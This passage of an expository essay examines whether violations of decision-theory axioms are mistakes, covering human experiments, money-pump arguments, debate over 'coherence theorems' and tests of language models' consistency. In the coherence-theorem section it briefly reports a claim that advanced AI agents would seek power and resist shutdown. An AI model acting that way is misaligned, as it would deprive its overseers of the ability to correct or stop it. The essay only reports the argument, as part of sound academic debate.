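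Mongin suggests using the experiment itself to identify the rational subjects. He reads Allais as saying that a rational person makes her choices according to general rules that she is prepared to defend. An experimenter could ask people to make choices, then rate several general rules, then make new choices. Those whose final choices agree with the rules they endorsed would count as rational. Someone who endorses independence and then breaks it would not count, nor would someone who endorses taking a guaranteed prize and then gambles. Mongin reports one attempt along these lines, a 2017 doctoral thesis by Vincent Eli. Among the people Eli classed as rational, more endorsed a rule favouring certainty than a rule based on expected utility.

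This procedure removes people who are confused about their own principles, but not people with bad principles. A gambler who always bets on the number he believes is "due" would pass.

### Arguing with the participants

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested several axioms on 38 business people. In his version of Allais's problem, they made both choices and then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants. One answer satisfied independence and the other broke it, and each came with reasons. They said which answer they preferred and why, and then discussed the answers with MacCrimmon. During these interviews they moved towards satisfying independence. But an interviewer may persuade people to accept an argument while trying only to explain it.

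In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used a second round of choices instead of an interview. Their 29 participants first chose between hypothetical gambles. Those who made Allais's choices then read an argument for the sure-thing principle from a fictional Dr S, and the others read an argument for Allais's choices from a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their answers, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive. Dietrich and colleagues report that 59% made Allais's choices before reading the arguments, but Mongin gives the same share, 17 of 29, for the choices made afterwards.

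Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order with 39 other people, who rated both arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favour Dr A's argument, but the choices clearly fitted expected utility. So people can prefer the argument for breaking an axiom and still satisfy it. MacCrimmon and a colleague later found something similar when they asked 19 people to rate general rules from 0 to 10. Ten of them always chose in line with expected utility on problems like Allais's, but on average these ten rated the rules of expected utility below a rule favouring certainty.

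These results could not settle much, because the groups were so small and no real money was at stake. Economists at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 participants, who knew that one of their choices would determine their pay. Each participant read an argument against their own choices and then made the two choices again.

| | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
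|---|---|---|
| Satisfied the sure-thing principle | 87 | 86 |
| Broke it | 60 | 61 |

After reading the arguments, 32 people who had broken the principle satisfied it, and 33 who had satisfied it broke it, so the total number of violations hardly changed. But the violations became more systematic. At first, they were split about evenly between Allais's choices and the opposite ones. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones.

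The economists concluded that violating the principle can be reasonable. But the totals make Savage's argument look weaker than it was. Of the 60 people who read it, 32 (53%) switched to satisfying the principle, while 31 of the 87 who read Allais's argument (36%) switched to his choices. The two effects cancelled out because more people read Allais's argument. However, half of the 32 people who switched after reading Savage's argument had been breaking the principle in the direction that nobody defends, so they were easy to persuade. The experiment shows that a good argument on either side can change many people's choices.

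### Wanting a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to avoid arguing with participants by first asking them which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy. There were 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. If a participant broke an axiom she had chosen, the only argument against her choices was her own earlier decision.

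The experiment covered six axioms. Transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance are familiar by now. The others were:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the condition on larger and smaller menus that Sen's guest broke when choosing cake.
- **Branch independence:** if two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with something else in both does not change which you prefer.
- **Consistency:** you choose the same way whenever you face the same pair.

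Participants saw each axiom as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They decided whether to let the experimenters apply it to later choices they had not yet seen. For example, if someone accepted transitivity and later chose A over B and B over C for real money, the experimenters automatically gave her A rather than C. If she had declined the axiom, she made that last choice herself.

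Some people might accept a rule just because an experimenter offers it, or because it saves them the effort of choosing. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered a control version of each axiom with its conclusion reversed. The control for transitivity was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you choose C over A. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the controls only about 10% of the time.

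They then answered 33 questions about lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to produce as many violations as possible. People who wanted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had declined it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Finally, participants who had broken a rule they wanted saw the rule and their choices side by side, with a neutral explanation of which choices would have followed the rule. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Both the original and the revised decisions could determine their pay.

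| Rule | Wanted it | Conflicts | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
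| All six axioms | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six controls | about 10% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases people made other changes, such as switching to a different violation.)

When people resolved a conflict between an axiom and their lottery choices by changing only one of them, they usually changed the choices. When the conflict was with a control rule, they more often dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore interpret many violations of the axioms as mistakes by the participants' own standards, though they don't claim that violations are mistakes in general.

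The overall figure of 47% is an average of rates that differ widely between axioms. People changed their lottery choices in only about 31% of the conflicts involving dominance or independence, which made up 62% of all conflicts, and in about 72% of those involving the other four axioms. With fewer questions about dominance, the average would have been higher.

Dominance was the most popular axiom, yet people left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Many of them probably didn't see why one lottery was better than the other, or didn't think it was worth the effort to find out. The same could be true of people who leave violations of independence unresolved, so their inaction is weak evidence that they reject the axiom.

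Fatigue may also have contributed. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, people had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of them unresolved at the first opportunity for an axiom and 65% at the last.

### How good is the evidence on independence?

The results are much less clear for independence, the axiom in Savage's own case. In the laboratory, people changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 34% of conflicts and to fit its reversed control in 24%. There were only 29 conflicts with the control, and the overall patterns of revision did not differ significantly between the two.

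Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. Three quarters wanted independence and one quarter wanted the control, but people revised their choices in almost the same way for both.

| Rule (online) | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence | 31% | 22% | 41% |

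Nobody thinks rationality requires following the reversed rule. If people revise their choices to fit it as often as they do to fit independence, then the revisions alone are no reason to think that those who revised to fit independence had recognised a mistake. However, the people who accepted the reversed rule may have been unusually confused, since those who did worse on questions about the instructions were more likely to want it.

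In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms. But they found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes only for independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, not for independence, dominance, branch independence or consistency. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

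That explanation fits dominance and independence, which involve comparing or mixing probabilities. It is less convincing for consistency, which only requires people to make the same choice twice. People changed their choices in 79% of the original conflicts with that axiom, but its control had only seven conflicts, too few for a useful comparison.

### Counting people who never wanted the rule

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the original design favoured the axioms. It compared them with absurd reversed rules, and almost any sensible rule looks attractive next to those. It also didn't remind participants why they might want to break an axiom, or let those who had declined an axiom revise their choices.

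Their experiment at the University of Bonn tested dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency that requires people to treat lotteries alike if they offer the same chances of the same prizes. They left out the controls and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Every participant then reviewed all their choices for each axiom at once, whether or not they had broken it.

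They also chose lotteries that might make people worry about regret. In this example, one random draw decides the result of both lotteries:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 is better according to stochastic dominance. Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, and Lottery 2 only 58%. However, someone who picks Lottery 1 may end up in the last column and win nothing, knowing that Lottery 2 would have paid her €30. Someone who picks Lottery 2 can miss out on at most €21. A person who particularly dislikes large regrets could therefore prefer Lottery 2. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes in the same proportions, 42% of 90 people did.

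Without the controls, people wanted the axioms only 61% of the time on average. The figure was 83% for dominance but 40% for branch independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had liked almost as much as the other axioms. The missing controls may explain some of this drop, but Herweg and colleagues also used more precise diagrams and qualified some of the rules.

A violation counted as a mistake if the person changed her lottery choices to fit the axiom and wanted to follow the axiom at the end. It counted as intentional if she kept breaking the axiom and did not want to follow it at the end. Of the 240 cases that met one of these definitions, about 70% were intentional.

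| Axiom | Intentional share of clear cases |
|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% |
| Transitivity | 73% |
| Consistency | 75% |
| Branch independence | 91% |

Much of the apparent conflict between this result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's comes from whom each team counted. If Anna and Ben both break transitivity and leave everything unchanged when they review their choices, but only Anna wanted the rule at the start, Herweg and colleagues treat her case as unclear and his as an intentional violation. Ben may have thought about transitivity and rejected it, but he may also have misunderstood the diagram or simply preferred to make his own choices.

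Cases like Ben's strongly affect the total, because only 29% of the intentional violations came from people who had wanted the axiom at the start and then dropped it. Among people who had wanted the axiom, the reported percentages imply 71 mistakes and 49 intentional violations. In this group, mistakes were clearly more common than intentional violations for dominance, but there was no significant difference between the two for the other three axioms.

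Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach has the opposite weakness. They followed up only with people who wanted to follow an axiom, which left out anyone who had understood it and rejected it from the start. Allais, for example, would have declined the independence axiom and then made his two choices, which violate it. He would have had no conflict to resolve, so they would have learned nothing from him about whether violations are mistakes.

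The possibility of regret affected the results less than which people were counted. Herweg and colleagues showed 112 other people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, which hid which prizes from the two lotteries would occur together. Nobody broke dominance in this version, because the lists made the better lottery obvious. But for the other three axioms, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional.

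### Why do people revise their choices?

A participant who changes a choice to fit an axiom may do so because she thinks the axiom is right, wants to look consistent, or assumes that the experimenter knows better.

Deference to the experimenter can't explain all of the revisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented the controls in the same way as the axioms, but people changed their lottery choices to fit the controls less than half as often. At Osnabrück, the two arguments came from the same source, but one was more persuasive than the other. The economists there also report a related experiment in which some people read both sides' arguments and others read only one side's. The two groups switched at similar rates, even though reading both sides left people with no clear advice to follow.

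People also revise their choices when no one mentions an axiom. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked people how they would invest their retirement savings, putting the decision in several forms that anyone who satisfies certain axioms would answer the same way. They then pointed out where a person's answers differed and explained the inconsistency, without stating a general rule. On average, people revised their answers to agree with the independence axiom.

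In other studies, experimenters simply let people reconsider their choices or face the same problems again, and overall their choices came closer to expected utility. Paolo Crosetto and Alexia Gaudeul found that the attraction effect, as in Brun's restaurant example, also weakened when people could revise their choices. Nobody had shown these participants a rule they might defer to or an inconsistency that might embarrass them, so at least some violations seem to be hasty choices that people correct by themselves.

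A wish to look consistent is harder to rule out. It would not explain why people favour the axioms over the controls, because dropping either kind of rule also removes the conflict. When people had accepted both an axiom and its reversed version and then dropped just one, 89% dropped the reversed one. But someone who has endorsed a sensible general principle may find it more embarrassing to abandon it than to change a choice between two small lotteries. Real payment discourages changes made only to look consistent, but only if people care much which lottery they get.

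People who change their choices to fit an axiom may often have had no clear preference to begin with. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants said that the choices that broke the rules had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched all of them to what the rule would pick. Someone like this uses the axiom to settle a choice she was unsure about. That doesn't show she would obey it if she strongly preferred an option that broke it, the way many people prefer a guaranteed million.

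A second round with different problems, as Mongin suggests, would help show whether people have accepted independence as a norm or only wanted to tidy up their answers. People who have accepted it should apply it to new choices, or at least notice when they break it, while the others have no reason to do either. Neither Nielsen and Rehbeck nor Herweg and colleagues gave people new problems after they had revised their choices. Letting people explain the argument for the axiom in their own words before revising would also help, since the results for dominance suggest that many don't understand what they have done wrong.

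Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment offers some indirect evidence about more reflective people. Participants took a test of questions that have a tempting wrong answer but that people tend to get right if they stop to think. Among participants whose lottery choices conflicted with independence, 36% of those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it. Of those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. People who dropped it also took longer to respond, typically 41 seconds compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. They may have been more confused or thinking harder. But these figures don't support the idea that people who reflect more carefully will side with Savage.

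## Does being open to exploitation show that a preference is irrational?

People who think carefully about independence still disagree about it, so its defenders have looked for an argument that doesn't rely on the axiom's intuitive appeal. Their main candidate is the money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that ends in a loss. If violating an axiom exposes someone to such a loss, she seems to have made a mistake by her own standards.

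### The simple pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a trader $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes how someone might come to have cyclic preferences. In 1955 a dean has three contracts for a new recruit: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). When the pay differs by only $500, the recruit chooses prestige, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But $1,000 matters more to her than prestige, so she prefers C to A. The dean takes a $20 bribe from her for each swap until she has her first contract back and is $60 poorer.

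She could avoid this by never paying for anything, but then it would be unclear in what sense she prefers one contract to another. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y would give up at least a little of something she cares about, not necessarily money, to get X. Even if one objects that the pump shows only a conflict between her circular preferences and her wish to keep her money, she couldn't escape it by dropping that wish alone. She would also have to stop caring about her time, her effort and anything else the dean could accept instead.

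### Looking ahead

The recruit loses $60 because she considers each offer by itself. Suppose instead that she knows the whole sequence in advance. Gustafsson requires this of any convincing money pump, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. She can then reason backwards. She would accept the third swap if she reached it, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C, so she accepts the first swap and refuses the second. She has then paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

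Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that looking ahead leads to a loss. The recruit holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the recruit accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A but pays $20 | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She gets B | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets C | She keeps A for free |

At offer 3 she would take C, which she prefers to A, so offer 2 is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between B and A minus $20, and she prefers A minus $20. She pays the dean $20 to go away, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. With enough earlier rounds, he could in principle make her pay more than $1 million.

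This version also assumes less about the recruit's foresight than some others. Gustafsson considers a pump in which the dean repeats the offers the recruit refuses, and the recruit has to predict that she would choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. Here, accepting any offer ends the sequence, so the argument does not depend on that prediction.

### Keeping to a plan

The recruit could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers, and then stick to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice. The difficulty comes at offer 3, when she can have C and prefers it to A.

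Gustafsson examines several accounts of how an agent with circular preferences might keep to her plan. If she refuses C while still preferring it, she acts against her own preferences, which already take into account everything she cares about. If making the plan changes her preferences, she avoids exploitation only by giving up the circular preferences that the argument was meant to criticise. She might be able to force herself to keep to the plan, but that would be an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and it could cost more than the dean's bribe.

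She might instead care about keeping to her plan, or about not being exploited. This brings back the problem of redescription, because "A for $20, when A was free" could count as a different outcome from "A for $20". Like Broome, Gustafsson allows such distinctions only if it is rational to care about them, and he thinks it is irrational to care about lost opportunities for their own sake. They are sunk costs, like the price of a cinema ticket when you are deciding whether to leave a bad film.

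These replies rely on a premise he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about, not on options no longer available.

Not everyone will accept this. Someone who refuses a cigarette because she resolved last week to quit doesn't seem irrational, even if she would now rather smoke. Keeping to plans can also be useful. In a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a man from the desert only if he expects the man to pay him once they reach town. If the man always reconsiders his plans, he will have no reason to pay by then, and a driver who can predict this will leave him behind. The man would be better off being resolute, but it is less clear that paying the driver is rational once the man is safe.

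### Why a certain loss, and why any possible one?

The argument needs two more premises. The first is that knowingly paying for something you could have kept for free is irrational. The second is that preferences that would force you to do this in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation, so the argument also applies to people who will never meet a corrupt dean. Gustafsson defends the second premise by saying that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on the situation you happen to be in.

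No experiment could establish either premise. We could observe how often people with circular preferences lose money, but a critic could accept the results and still deny that such losses are a sign of irrationality.

Gustafsson also has to distinguish paying for nothing from missing out on a gain. Suppose someone offers you a little more money each time you agree to continue, but if you never stop, he takes it all back and charges you a fee. Whenever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Even someone with orderly preferences must miss out on a sure gain here, so missing out can't by itself show irrationality. Critics may wonder why losing $20 should then count so heavily against someone, when failing to collect $20 would leave her equally poor.

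The money pump argument therefore still relies on intuitions, but about losses and past options rather than the axiom. This is progress if people who doubt the axiom share those intuitions, which seems more likely for circular preferences than for violations of independence.

### Pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity

The drinker with a thousand cups of coffee breaks weak transitivity, but her strict preferences don't form a cycle. She is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so she won't pay to swap one for the next. Gustafsson shows how to construct a cycle from such preferences. Suppose she can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. We offer her three gambles on the roll of a die.

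| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Gamble 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

Gamble 1 is as good to her as gamble 2 on any roll from 1 to 4 and better on a 5 or 6, so by dominance she should prefer gamble 1. In the same way, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These preferences form a cycle, so the usual money pump will work on her. The argument adds dominance as a premise, which is hard to reject, but it also assumes completeness.

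In the money pump for Allais's choices, a woman who prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A starts with a gamble on a coin toss that gives her 2A on heads and 1B on tails. Her overall chance of each prize is the same as in a gamble that gives her 2B on heads and 1A on tails.

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A on heads, 1B on tails | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 2B on heads, 1A on tails | 45% | 50% | 5% |

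After the toss, an exploiter will offer to swap 2A for 2B, or 1B for 1A, for $2. She would accept either swap, so she would pay $2 for the same overall chances she started with. She foresees this, so before the toss she accepts the exploiter's offer to leave her alone for $1. But she could have kept her original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson needs only a mild form of dominance to conclude that the agent would rather pay $1 than $2 for the same chances. The argument relies more on separability, which requires her, if the coin lands tails, to choose between 1A and 1B as though there had never been a coin. Someone who rejects independence can reply that the risk she has just run still matters to her. Separability rules out being influenced by results that can no longer happen, much as independence rules out being influenced by the part of a gamble that both options share,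 so anyone who finds independence too strict has a similar reason to doubt separability. The pump may persuade people who are undecided, but separability is an obvious premise for Allais's defenders to reject.

Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump in defense of continuity. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, but would not accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. If she has two bars and a tiny risk of death, she will pay some fixed amount to remove the risk, even if the risk is only one in a trillion. An exploiter can take the payment and almost certainly give her nothing of value in return. But her loss is not certain, because the payment might save her life.

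### Agents that can't compare two options

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), contrasts two examples. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot we add a dollar to. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. She has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

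Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. She prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. If she starts with A+, she may swap it for B and then swap B for A. She would then have lost a dollar through two swaps that her preferences allowed but didn't require.

Gustafsson therefore looks for a pump that forces her to lose. He argues that making both swaps is irrational and that the second can't be the mistake, because she doesn't prefer B to A, so the first must be, whatever she does afterwards. He concludes that she should not give up an option if doing so could leave her with a worse version of it but not with anything she prefers to it.

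This rule makes her exploitable. Suppose she holds the egg and knows she will get up to four offers. The offers stop when she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the egg but pays $1 |
| 2 | She keeps the egg but pays $2 |
| 3 | She gets the album |
| 4 | She gets the album but pays $1 |

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. At offer 3 she therefore takes the album, to avoid the risk of paying $1 for it. At offer 2 she again has no preference, this time between the album and the egg minus $2, so she might accept or refuse. At offer 1 she therefore pays $1 to avoid the risk of paying $2.

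A commenter on Thornley's post objected that this treats options she can't compare as if they were equally good. A small risk of paying an extra dollar can settle a choice between equally good options, but it need not settle her choice between the egg and the album. If it doesn't, she has no reason to accept offer 3 or offer 1.

Thornley proposes a different solution. The agent can refuse to choose any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, it refuses to swap B for A, because it prefers A+ to A. It loses nothing, and its preferences remain incomplete.

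Thornley also proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that it knows the offers in advance, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the rule forbids A after the agent has turned down A+, and the agent likes the only other option even less than A. Then both remaining options are worse than A+, and the agent would have foreseen this and kept A+.

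The rule needed one amendment. Suppose you turn down a sure prize for a gamble that looks better, and the gamble goes badly. If someone then offers you a slightly smaller version of the sure prize, the original rule forbids you to take it, even though it is better than what you have. Thornley agreed that the rule should apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

A simpler rule, which Thornley attributes to John Wentworth, is to trade only for something you strictly prefer. This also prevents the loss of the dollar, but it can make an agent miss a gain. Suppose an agent holds A and could swap it for B, then swap B for A+. It will refuse the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, so it will never get the dollar.

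Thornley's rule breaks separability, because it makes the choice between B and A depend on whether the agent used to have A+. Gustafsson accepts that an agent can keep to a plan in such cases without acting against its preferences, but he thinks departing from the plan would not be irrational either. His point matters for what rationality requires, but much less for whether an agent with incomplete preferences will lose money, because the agent can follow the rule even if rationality doesn't require it.

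### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley was responding to an argument that had been popular among AI safety researchers for about fifteen years. Its proponents cite theorems that they say show that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility risks choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. They say advanced AI agents will avoid such strategies and will therefore maximise expected utility. Many add that such agents would probably seek power and resist shutdown.

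Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to expected utility, not to losses. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some assignment of positive probabilities to every possible circumstance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect the preference axioms to losses, but they depend on premises such as separability, so their conclusions are not theorems.

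Some critics replied that "coherence theorem" is a loose label that obviously covers von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. Thornley was willing to give up the label but kept his objection, because the argument about AI needs a theorem about dominated strategies. Another critic said that nobody believes every advanced AI must fit the theory perfectly, because an agent could violate an axiom in some trivial case that never arises. Thornley answered that he was disputing a weaker claim, that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The agent with the egg and the album is a counterexample to that claim if it follows the rule.

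One commenter tried to supply the missing theorem by adding two money pumps to the complete class theorem. The first was the usual pump against circular preferences. In the second, when the agent had no preference between two options, a trader would swap them in whichever direction lost the agent money. Thornley replied that the first pump rules out only circular preferences, which an agent can avoid without having transitive preferences, and that the rule about past options blocks the second.

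The most damaging replies concern what the agent knows. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A. An agent that knew about these offers would foresee this and choose A at the start. But Thornley admitted to being less convinced than before that we should assume such knowledge when predicting what AI agents will do. Without that assumption, there may be reason to expect their preferences to be transitive.

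Another commenter argued that an agent following Thornley's rule will eventually seem to have complete preferences, because each choice restricts later ones. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough range of choices, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen. So even if Thornley is right about the theorems, an observer might eventually be unable to tell such an agent from one that maximises expected utility.

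### Will competition make AI agents coherent?

Whether exploitable preferences are irrational is a separate question from whether capable AI agents will have them. The argument that they are irrational requires only that an exploiter could exist. The prediction that training or competition will push agents towards the axioms requires exploitation to be common and damaging enough to change how agents develop.

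Adam Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, argues that an agent with exploitable preferences is far from guaranteed to be exploited. Someone has to know about the preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to do so. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Losses can also arise without an exploiter. An agent that prefers being near apples to being near bananas, bananas to carrots, and carrots to apples might walk between them forever. But Bales thinks such cases give an agent reason to avoid only the losses likely to arise naturally, not every possible money pump.

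Satisfying the axioms also gives an agent little protection from exploitation. Most exploitation in real life involves force, lies or better information, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still fall for a fraud. Someone who wants the agent's money may just try another method if a money pump won't work. There are also easier ways to avoid money pumps than satisfying the axioms, such as refusing to trade with anyone who keeps taking money and returning the same goods.

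Making an agent's preferences consistent takes effort that developers could instead spend on making it better at spotting bad investments. Exactly maximising expected utility can also take an impractical amount of computation when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. Even an AI that designs its own successor might not want to remove a circular preference. If it prefers C to A, it has a reason not to build a successor that will pay to swap C for A.

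Majority voting can give any committee circular preferences, including a company board, yet boards still vote this way in companies under strong competitive pressure. They may rarely face anyone who can exploit these preferences, or the advantages of voting may be worth the risk.

Bales ends up predicting only that the risk of exploitation will push AI agents *closer* to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they often encounter and in which someone might exploit them. This weaker prediction seems more plausible, but it leaves open how close they will get, and it has little content unless we limit redescription.

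Unlike the premises of the normative argument, this prediction can be tested. Researchers could train similar agents in two markets, only one of which contains traders who look for circular preferences to exploit. If exploitation drives agents towards the axioms, violations should fall faster in the market with those traders. Researchers could also test whether the agents become more consistent only about the goods they trade or about unfamiliar ones too. List and Haigh found that professional traders make Allais's choices less often than students do, which fits the prediction, but this may be because more consistent people become traders.

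Researchers would also need to find out how an agent avoids losses. They could offer it A in exchange for B, sometimes as the first offer and sometimes after it has traded A+ for B. An agent with a preferential gap that follows Thornley's rule may accept A when the offer comes first but will refuse it after giving up A+. An agent with complete and stable preferences that was willing to trade A+ for B will refuse A in both cases.

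## What does it take to test an axiom on an AI model?

Most of the recent tests of the axioms on AI agents use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a text (the prompt) and computes a probability for every token, or piece of a word, that could come next. It then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. To test transitivity, an experimenter can write prompts that each describe two options, then record which one the model names.

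A model doesn't get tired, so an experimenter can ask it thousands of questions, and she can start a new session for each one so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. But the answers can change with the wording of the question, the order of the options and random sampling, and the model's training data probably includes many discussions of the Allais problem. What a test shows therefore depends on decisions that experimenters rarely face with human participants.

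### Chance and memory

Birnbaum criticised Regenwetter and colleagues for assuming that a person's choices are independent of each other. A language model's choices are independent if each question gets its own session, because nothing carries over from one session to the next.

Sometimes there is no need to repeat a question at all. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by producing a single token, usually "A" or "B". Seven of the models were open-weight, which means that anyone can download and inspect them, so the economists could read the score the model computed for each letter. These scores fix the odds:

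P(A) / P(B) = e^((score of A − score of B) / τ).

Here τ is the temperature, which the experimenter sets. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model picks A about 2.7 times as often as B at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as often at 0.5, and almost always at temperatures near 0. Economists have long used the same formula for human choices, with utilities in place of scores. Buchanan and Foster treat the scores as utilities too, but they still have to test whether scores from different prompts fit a single ranking, because nothing guarantees that they will.

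Whether a model passes can depend on the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 75% of the time. It fails the triangle inequality because 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, which is above the limit of 1. At a temperature of 2, the same scores produce each of these picks only 63% of the time, so the sum falls to about 0.90 and the model passes. The model fails Tversky's condition, weak stochastic transitivity, at both temperatures, because that condition depends only on which option in each pair the model picks more often.

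A model that has to answer in a single token also can't write out any reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster compare such answers to people's fast, intuitive judgements. Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they choose, and a model that violates an axiom when it has to answer at once may satisfy it after reasoning.

### What counts as one agent?

An axiom is violated only when one agent gives conflicting answers, so two people who rank tea and coffee differently don't violate any. With a language model, it is not obvious what counts as one agent. It could be the model in all its uses, the model with a particular set of instructions, or a single conversation.

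Users often assign a model a role, such as financial adviser. In an experiment in *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), models interpreted the same evidence about companies differently depending on the type of investor they were playing. Most of the effect remained when every role received the same documents. Users may want these differences, since a cautious investor and a speculator should get different recommendations. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews therefore suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role.

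A model's consistency may depend on the role it is asked to play. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide 25 budgets and varied the gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation of the person the model was playing. None of these changes significantly affected the models' CCEI scores. But Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models' choices much less consistent with GARP.

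Whether the model can see its earlier answers matters more. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. They checked three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1, and an event should be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. When each question had its own chat, the models usually broke a given rule in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma 4 in one of 30.

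A model that has just written that a team has a 40% chance of winning can easily work out that the team has a 60% chance of not winning. Asking all the questions in one long chat therefore tests whether a model can keep its answers consistent when it can see them, while using separate chats tests whether they are consistent even when it can't. The single chat is the fairer comparison with people, who remember at least some of their earlier answers during an experiment. Separate chats are closer to what happens when thousands of users each ask the same model one question.

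Showing a model all the budgets at once does not always help, though. The two smallest models Wang and colleagues tested chose less consistently when all 25 budgets were in one prompt than when they received them one after another, with the earlier ones still visible.

### Must paraphrases agree?

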